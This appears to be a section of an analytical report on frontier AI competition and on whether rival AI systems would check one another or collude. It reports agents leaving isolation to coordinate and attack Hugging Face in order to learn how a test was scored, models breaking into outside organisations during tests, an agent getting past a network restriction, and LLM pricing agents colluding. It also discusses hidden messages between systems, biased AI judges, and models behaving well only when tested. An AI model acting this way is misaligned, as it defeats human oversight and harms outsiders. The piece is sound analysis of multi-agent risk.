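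The differences in Arena scores are small partly because people voting on answers to everyday questions can't easily tell which model would do better at a week of programming. xAI was near the top in Arena but last among the nine companies in Epoch's scores three months later. In October Benaich still described a "three-lab race" between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Anthropic first on the Artificial Analysis index and Google first in Arena. In November Parekh called it a two-horse race. Whether the top tier has narrowed to two companies depends on whether Google's lower score on Epoch's index was temporary.

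#### Open-weight and Chinese models

Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. Epoch measured the lag for each day by finding the last date when the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The test was lenient, because an open-weight model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in just 5% of simulated re-estimates of the scores. When Epoch required the open-weight model's score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. This is more consistent with the average gap of eight points, which equals almost seven months of progress at the usual rate.

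Epoch thinks that even these numbers may be too small. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more to the public tests. The estimate also leaves out models with too few public results to be scored, and companies sometimes hold back their best models.

The lag was slightly shorter before, averaging three months between January 2023 and October 2025. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divided the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and chose benchmarks that mattered in each. They found that in every new era, open models took half as long as in the previous one to catch up with the first closed model.

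The two findings are compatible because Cloutier and colleagues measure the distance to the model that opened an era, while Epoch measures the distance to the best model at the time. By the time an open model matches the first closed model with a new ability, the leading companies have usually improved on it. Three eras also provide only two halvings, and Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of benchmarks was partly a matter of taste.

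According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and about the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months, and every frontier model in that period was American. The lag was similar in May 2026, when Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2, a score that the American model Gemini 3 Pro had passed six months earlier. *AI 2027* guessed that its fictional Chinese developer, DeepCent, would be six months behind in mid-2026, which is close to the measured lag.

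### Revenue and computing power

A company can dominate in market share as well as in capability. Competition authorities often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all the companies' market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal companies score 10 × 10², or 1,000. Squaring gives large companies extra weight. US guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

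Parekh puts Anthropic's revenue at $81 billion a year and OpenAI's at close to $70 billion. Neither number is audited. Both are run rates, which scale up recent revenue to a full year, and OpenAI's is the level it is heading towards. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* adds that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, which would be about $15 billion. Among these eight companies, Anthropic has 49% of the revenue, OpenAI has 42%, and the Chinese firms have 1.5% each if they are equal:

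49² + 42² + 6 × 1.5² ≈ **4,200**

This index is too high for the whole market because it leaves out Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Google sells AI inside its search, cloud and office products, so it is hard to decide how much of its revenue to count. But companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic would have to earn more than $100 billion a year combined to bring the index below 1,800, even if they were all tiny, and more if one or two of them were large.

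Use of AI models may be less concentrated than revenue, because open-weight models are much cheaper and can do a lot of work for little money. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, processed more than 40 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day in August 2026. That was twice as many as OpenAI handled through its interface for developers at the end of March. The comparison favors Fireworks because its figure is five months more recent, but it does suggest that firms across the economy are using a wider range of models than the revenue figures imply.

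Governments may further increase the number of competitors. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that military spending and the wish to avoid depending on America or China could help more countries build competitive AI industries. It expects smaller countries to gain most in applying AI and spreading it through the economy, where being slightly behind the frontier matters less.

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the world had AI computing power equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, and that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of it. Most of the total went to uses other than training and running the leading companies' models. OpenAI's share had grown over the previous year and was close to the 15% to 20% that AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expected the largest two or three AI companies to reach.

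Epoch AI found that five companies, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle, control about two-thirds of total AI computing capacity, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. If their shares were equal, they would add about 890 points (5 × 13.3²) to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration. Unequal shares would add more. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon. Google therefore supplies Anthropic, whose models compete with its own.

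Concentration among AI developers is separate from concentration among the suppliers of their computing power, though the scenarios combine the two. The fictional OpenBrain effectively owns its computing power, but either of the real leaders could lose much of its capacity if a supplier cut it off. A government that wanted to slow or merge AI projects might also find it easier to act through a few cloud companies.

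China is further behind in chips than in models. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, and their share has been falling. In the AI 2027 scenario, the Chinese developer DeepCent alone has 10%. Chinese developers can also rent chips, so they may use more than they own, but the difference between the two figures is large.

### What public scores miss

Public scores measure released models, and companies often have better models that they haven't released. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and it gave selected partners access before the public. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. Epoch's July data has no score for Mythos Preview. In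 late April, Anthropic's best scored model was five points behind OpenAI's, which would put it about four months behind. Anyone relying on the index would have thought Anthropic was well behind, although Mythos Preview was already in use.

OpenAI also has a stronger model than the public can use. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own chart of progress in log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). By Parekh's reading of the chart, log-perplexity fell from about 0.87 for GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February, to 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in the autumn, and is about 0.73 for an unreleased internal model.

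At the average pace of those months, the extra 0.03 represents a little over two months of progress. If that is right, OpenAI's internal model is further ahead of its public model than OpenAI's public models are ahead of Anthropic's. The estimate is rough because it relies on numbers read from a chart and because log-perplexity doesn't capture improvements in reasoning. Pachocki also warns that companies measure log-perplexity on different data, so it can't show whether OpenAI's internal model is better than Anthropic's.

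Anthropic has unreleased models too, so the gap between the companies' internal models could be smaller or larger than the gap between their public ones, or in the other company's favour. It may also become harder to see. Parekh cites an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at both companies no longer think their most capable internal models are safe to release, and that some want to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal doesn't by itself make it safe.

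If the companies stopped releasing their best models, the scores would show a tie only between the models they chose to sell. That would resemble *AI 2027*, in which the public sees weaker models from early 2027 on, except that two companies would also be hiding their progress from each other.

#### Leads in automating research

A hidden lead would matter most in the use of AI to do AI research. Benaich reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's measured research and development on models in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Researchers still set the tasks and supervise the work. Epoch found in October that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month.

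These numbers don't show which developer is ahead. Anthropic measures the share of work that its AI leads, while Epoch measures how much AI OpenAI's researchers use. Neither measures how much AI speeds up progress, because a company could use a great deal of AI and speed up only slightly. Use can't keep doubling every month for long, since a year of that would multiply it by about 4,000. Benaich thinks no one has yet demonstrated sustained improvement of AI by AI without human help.

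Internal access matters for research runs like one at Anthropic that used 31 million tokens of an unreleased model's output in 36 hours. Parekh estimates that this is about ten times what the most generous consumer plan allows in that time. Competitors can buy access only to the public model.

### What closes the gaps and what widens them

Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leading company finds a new method, trains an impressive model and releases it. Other companies then work out how it was done, repeat it and close the gap, partly by distillation (training on the leader's answers). Reasoning models fit this account. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and by May 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had an updated version of its open-weight model R1 that scored within a point of o1.

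Following also takes less computing power than leading. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, scored almost the same as GPT-5, which was eight and a half months older. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained it with about a seventh as much computing power. Using more computing power doesn't guarantee a lead either. xAI may have used seven or eight times as much for Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, but Grok 4 scored three points lower. Epoch calls its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, so the ratios could be well off.

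The scores can't show how much of the catching up came from distillation and how much from published papers, theft, or staff who took ideas to new employers, as *Thoughts on AI 2027* expected. The difference will matter if companies stop releasing their best models, because distillation could then bring other developers only as far as the best public models. If a company's internal model were two months ahead of the best public model, an open-weight model six months behind the public one would be about eight months behind the internal one.

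Differences in money and chips tend to widen the gap between developers. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to computing power and OpenAI about $750 billion, by Parekh's figures, while the six leading Chinese firms together earn about a tenth as much revenue as those two companies combined. This is the loop in Sytsma's model, in which wider use brings in income that pays for more chips. The average open-weight lag grew from three months to four in 2026, which is consistent with this loop, but the change is small and the two averages cover periods of very different length.

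Google is the clearest example so far of a leading company falling behind. It led the index in November 2025, and in February 2026 its best model was less than a point behind OpenAI's. By June the gap was six points, although Google owns far more computing power than either of the two leaders. Parent companies don't give all their chips to their AI laboratories, as Epoch AI points out, so Google's total computing power may matter less than the amount its researchers receive.

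OpenAI's and Anthropic's public scores have stayed close. Both were near 161 in June, two points apart in September, and apparently level in November, although Anthropic's AI was leading a rapidly growing share of its research over the same months. If automated research were already giving one company a compounding advantage, the scores should have started to diverge, unless that company was keeping the results internal. Even a lead of weeks could matter in the Lag-Attack-Defense model if attacks were fast enough.

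## Whether AI systems check one another or act together

OpenAI and Anthropic had roughly equal public models by late 2026, so a world with several AI systems of similar strength is a realistic possibility. Many people find this reassuring because one system might catch another's misbehaviour or help people resist it. People lose that protection if the systems make the same mistakes at the same time or work together against them.

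Three patterns are easy to confuse. Copies of one model can cooperate, rival companies' models can fail in similar ways without any contact, and rival companies' models can form an alliance. By late 2026, agents from one company had cooperated in a real attack, and models from several companies had failed in similar ways, but no alliance between rival companies' models had been confirmed outside experiments.

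### Why rival systems might side with one another

Suppose several companies have each built a system smarter than any human, and nobody is sure what goals the systems have. One proposal is to reward each system for reporting the others. If the systems' goals conflict with ours, they probably conflict with one another too, so no system is likely to be loyal to the rest.

A writer on the Alignment Forum argues that this would fail, because strong parties can cooperate at a weaker party's expense without being loyal to each other. He compares the situation to that of a community that two colonial powers want to exploit. Its leader offers to help one power trap the other. The offer is good, but the two powers talk to each other much more often than either talks to the leader, and they understand each other better. Either power can use the offer to bargain with the other, which can outbid the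 leader. Eventually they divide the territory between them.

The argument depends on who can communicate most easily with whom, and history supports it only in part. Britain and France competed for Indigenous allies in eighteenth-century North America for decades, which gave Indigenous nations influence. They lost much of it when Britain won. A weaker party may therefore gain from a rivalry, but only while it lasts.

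More technical versions of the argument give superhuman systems extra ways to cooperate:

- *Prediction*: systems that reason very well may reason alike, so each could work out what the others will do and cooperate without exchanging a message.
- *Inspection*: systems that can read one another's code could check that a promise is sincere, or jointly build a successor that pursues a mixture of their goals, as they do in Veld's scenario. People couldn't join this deal, because they don't know how to specify their own values precisely enough to check that the successor has them.
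- *Hidden messages*: systems could hide information in ordinary text or code that human supervisors read without noticing anything.

AI systems may not be able to act together reliably. A modern AI system is a huge collection of numbers that nobody can read like ordinary code, and its rivals may not be able to read it either. Even if they could, they would have to be sure that no copy running elsewhere would break the deal. Two systems that predict each other perfectly may each predict that the other will betray it. And if some of the systems are partly aligned, they might form a coalition with people against the rest.

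A simple calculation shows why independence matters so much. Suppose a system values its share of a successful conspiracy at 40, a failed conspiracy at −10, and the reward for reporting the others at 5. If the conspiracy succeeds with probability p, joining is worth

40p − 10(1 − p)

which is more than 5 only if p is above 30%. Suppose also that a single report is enough to expose the plot, and that each system thinks any other system has a 70% chance of keeping quiet. With two systems, the plot has a 70% chance of staying secret, so joining pays. With five independent systems, all four of the others have to keep quiet, which has a probability of 0.7⁴, or 24%, so reporting pays. But if the five systems all decide alike, as copies of one model might, the chance stays at about 70% and joining pays again.

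These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that people would understand a report and keep their promise to reward it. Still, it suggests that having many systems protects people only if the systems make separate decisions.

### Systems of unrelated design

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post from the Foresight Institute, which funds research on decentralised AI, argues for having many AI systems. It says that many companies and users would together put more effort into testing AI systems than one central organisation could, so a deceptive system would be less likely to go unnoticed. It also recommends building computer systems from isolated parts, each with only the access it needs, so that a failure in one part doesn't spread.

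In a safety technique called *debate*, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, and each has a reason to expose the other's false claims. A comment under the post suggests that debate would be more convincing if the two systems had unrelated designs, because they would seem less likely to be colluding. The comment adds that people who could no longer defeat either of two warring superintelligences might still be able to decide which one wins.

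The post and the case for an alliance differ less over the technology than over who would benefit from it. The post expresses hope that AI assistants able to read one another's code will help their users make deals they couldn't otherwise trust. The same ability would let misaligned systems trust one another. The outcome depends on whether the assistants are aligned with their users to begin with.

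It also matters how unrelated the designs really are. Experiments can measure how far similar training data and methods make rival companies' models alike.

### Making the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison, covering more than 350 models from many developers. It measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. This avoids counting two models as alike just because both are usually right.

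On a Stanford University leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a leaderboard of 349 models run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

Pairs from the same company agreed more, by about two percentage points on the Stanford leaderboard and seven on the other. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. On the Stanford leaderboard, accuracy had a larger effect than sharing a company. This is worrying for anyone who plans to use the best models to check one another.

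Random guessing is an easy baseline to exceed, however, because test writers include wrong answers that look right, and people who make mistakes also tend to choose the same ones. If the official answer to a question is itself wrong, the best models will agree on an answer that counts as an error. Some of the shared errors may therefore be harmless.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem in a more recent legal test. When 15 models answered questions about Colombia's legal system, those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote was 84% accurate, compared with 91% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98% of the questions, but the correct models were often outvoted.

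In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from three leading developers, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. For human forecasters, Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3.

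A standard formula turns a correlation into an equivalent number of independent forecasters. If N forecasters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the group is worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. For Spiro's three models, this is 3 / 2.54, or about 1.2. Adding two more companies' models to the first therefore gains very little.

The true gain is probably somewhat larger, because Spiro measures an error as the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1). By this measure, two models that answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, although neither would be biased towards anything. The three models are also about two years old.

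Running more copies of a single model also adds little. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A simulated market of ten copies was right 68% of the time, while a single copy was right 70% of the time. Spiro found a higher correlation between models from three different companies, but the two studies measure errors differently, so this doesn't show that copies are more independent than rival models.

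Shared errors weaken oversight even if no system tries to protect another. Suppose two systems each miss 10% of the dangerous actions they review. If their errors are independent, both miss the same action 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.68, both miss it about 7% of the time. The second system then catches less than a third of the actions the first one misses, instead of nine tenths.

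This kind of failure is hard to notice. *Scaling Sameness*, by the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, points out that several systems that are wrong in the same way look exactly like several systems that have confirmed a result. The institute recommends treating unanimous agreement on a new or ambiguous question as a warning sign, and adding human review or simple rule-based checks.

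### Whether models favour their own kind

An AI reviewer could also be more lenient with models related to it. This matters because developers often use one model to grade another's answers.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four families of open-weight models from different developers (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). Judges from every family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total. No judge graded its own answers.

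The judges from all four families favoured their own family's answers. For example, the Gemma judge gave Gemma's answers 54.3% of the available support, while the other three judges gave them 45.9% on average. This difference of 8.4 percentage points was the largest, and Llama's was the smallest at 3.4 points. Comparing different judges on the same answers matters because otherwise a family that wrote better answers would look biased when its own judge preferred them.

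The bias seems to reflect familiarity more than loyalty. Judges found text from their own model family about twice as predictable, and accounting for this reduced the estimated bias by 61%. The judges also had a more basic reliability problem, changing their verdict in 55% of comparisons when the order of the two answers was reversed.

Other results also suggest that loyalty isn't the main cause. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models that graded medical answers ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did. This bias shrank slightly when the models were told who had written each answer, but it should have grown if they were trying to help themselves. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) found no bias towards their own answers in four small models that graded texts against regulatory requirements.

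Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider. The mechanism doesn't require any preference. A judge that decides whether an answer is right by comparing it with its own answer accepts every mistake it would have made itself.

Agents can become loyal to a group, but this seems to depend on what they have seen. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), agents favoured their own group after watching its members favour one another, but favoured the other group if they had watched their own group do so. Agents that could keep track of individuals sided with a generous outsider over a stingy member of their own group.

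These biases are small, such as grading a related model's essay a few points too high, and they don't show what a model would do if people were about to shut a related model down. But a developer that uses one version of its model to monitor another might have a monitor that is slightly too trusting and misses the same things as the model it is watching.

### Agents that raise prices together

Pricing experiments test cooperation more directly, because each agent can gain by undercutting the others. Economists use *collusion* for prices above the competitive level even if nobody has agreed on them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, likewise uses the word for a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without implying intent.

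Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of AI agents in charge of competing firms. The agents were told to maximise long-term profit, with no mention of cooperating, and could not message each other. They quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. In an August 2026 version of the paper, the result still held for GPT-5.2 with a high level of reasoning.

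Fish and colleagues also found part of the cause. They stopped a simulation partway through, replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, and let the simulation continue. The agent then set much higher prices. Agents can therefore keep prices high because they expect rivals to retaliate against price cuts, without trusting those rivals or wanting to help them.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested whether this still happens when the agents come from different developers. Four firms set prices for 200 rounds, and each firm's agent used a cheap model from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek. Lee ran each combination 20 times. The competitive price was 1.33, and the price that would maximise the firms' combined profit was 2.05. In the table, 0 means competitive profits and 1 means the profits of a monopoly.

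| Models running the four firms | Collusion index | Average price | Runs near monopoly profit, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 17 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 16 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 5 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 4 |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 19 |
| Two Claude and two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 5 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 3 |

The most collusive market had models from two competing developers. Gemini always started at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, and both stopped cutting prices before reaching the competitive level. In markets that mixed models, the model that kept the price high often earned less than partners with slightly lower prices. Gemini therefore helped the others without being told to, mostly at its own expense.

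The GPT market has a negative score because its prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying. Customers were worse off than they would have been under a well-run monopoly, although the agents rarely mentioned cooperation in their notes. An outcome can harm people without benefiting the AI systems or the firms that use them.

The market with one model from each developer had almost competitive prices, which is weak support for diversity. Lee tested seven mixtures, and after a correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between this market and the average single-model market was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12). When all the mixtures were taken together, mixing developers made no clear difference.

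A separate experiment supports the same conclusion. According to Lee's summary, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) paired models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as competing producers and found that pairs from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Telling the agents not to collude did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.

Cooperating on prices is easy because the agents only have to recognize that high prices are profitable. They don't need to plan together or hide their cooperation from a supervisor. The experiments therefore show that models from competing developers can jointly harm outsiders, but not that they would conspire against the people who run them.

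### What happened in the 2026 tests

The clearest case of agents working together outside an experiment on cooperation came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its agents' cyber abilities. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but according to an investigation METR published in August, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

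The agents all belonged to one company, so the cooperation was between copies or closely related systems, not rivals. It still weakens the idea that many agents provide many checks, because the attack went ahead even though about 500 agents didn't take part. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* suggests that cooperation could spread because agents copy what they see their group doing, but it is only a guess that this happened here.

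METR's findings about motive also limit what the attack shows. The agents seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the test was scored, which could help them get a good result, rather than to free themselves or take power from people. But sharing a test was enough for them to organise themselves, even without a larger shared ambition.

Rival companies' models have also failed in similar ways, with no sign that the models were in contact. In July, Anthropic disclosed that two of its released models and an internal one had broken into three outside organisations during wrongly configured tests, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters. Meta and Google also disclosed that their models had entered outside organisations during tests.

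These incidents count as correlated failure. Companies train their models to be persistent at difficult tasks, then test them on tasks where the goal is to break into computers, so models from different companies may all cross a test's boundary if it is faulty. If several companies hired the same contractor to build their tests, one setup mistake could also cause incidents at all of them, and those incidents would be weaker evidence about the models.

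The closest thing to contact between different systems came in September, when an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a network restriction and asked an outside chatbot a question, according to the Press Trust of India. This led to OpenAI's second training pause. But the agent was using the chatbot as a tool, and there is no sign that the chatbot was pursuing a goal of its own.

No alliance between competing companies' models has been confirmed, but that is only weak evidence that they wouldn't form one. Companies mostly test their own models, so competitors' models have had few chances to interact under close observation. They are more likely to interact in ordinary business. Fish and colleagues note that several airlines have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI. A study of older pricing software, cited by Lee, gives a hint of what could happen. It found that profit margins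 at German petrol stations rose when both stations in a local market adopted the software, but not when only one did.

The setting in which AI systems interact also affects who could stop them. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that one organisation controls, agents that several organisations run under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet with nobody in charge. OpenAI could switch off all 1,200 of its agents. But if agents from ten companies raised prices together or spread a harmful plan, each company could switch off only its own, and might not want to go first.

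### From small cases to superhuman systems

Most of these experiments used cheap or older models, short tasks and low stakes, so they are better evidence that something can happen than that it can't. If simple agents with no way to talk can keep prices high, more capable agents presumably can too. But weak agents may fail to conspire because they lack the skill, so their failure is little evidence that stronger agents would also fail.

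More capable systems could also be harder to observe. METR could count the messages in July because the agents had left them where investigators could read them. A system that could hide its messages would leave fewer for investigators to find, so as systems become more capable, finding no messages becomes weaker evidence that they are not acting together.

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more errors, which suggests that rival systems will become less useful as checks on one another. Extending this trend to superhuman systems is risky because it was measured on questions with one right answer, and systems that agree on the facts can still have completely different goals.

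Shared errors are therefore poor evidence that systems would form an alliance. Systems can form an alliance only if they can find one another, see a joint gain, and trust each other to keep a deal. The pricing agents could see one another's prices, and a mistake cost them only some profit in the next round. A plot against humans would offer far larger gains, but a betrayed system might be shut down or retrained before it could retaliate.

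A more relevant experiment would give models from several developers a chance to report one another's sabotage for a reward, and then vary the reward, the models' ability to communicate and the number of developers involved. Repeating it with each new generation of models would show whether stronger models become more likely to report one another or to cover for one another. Even then, a model that recognised the test might behave well during it but not when the stakes were real.
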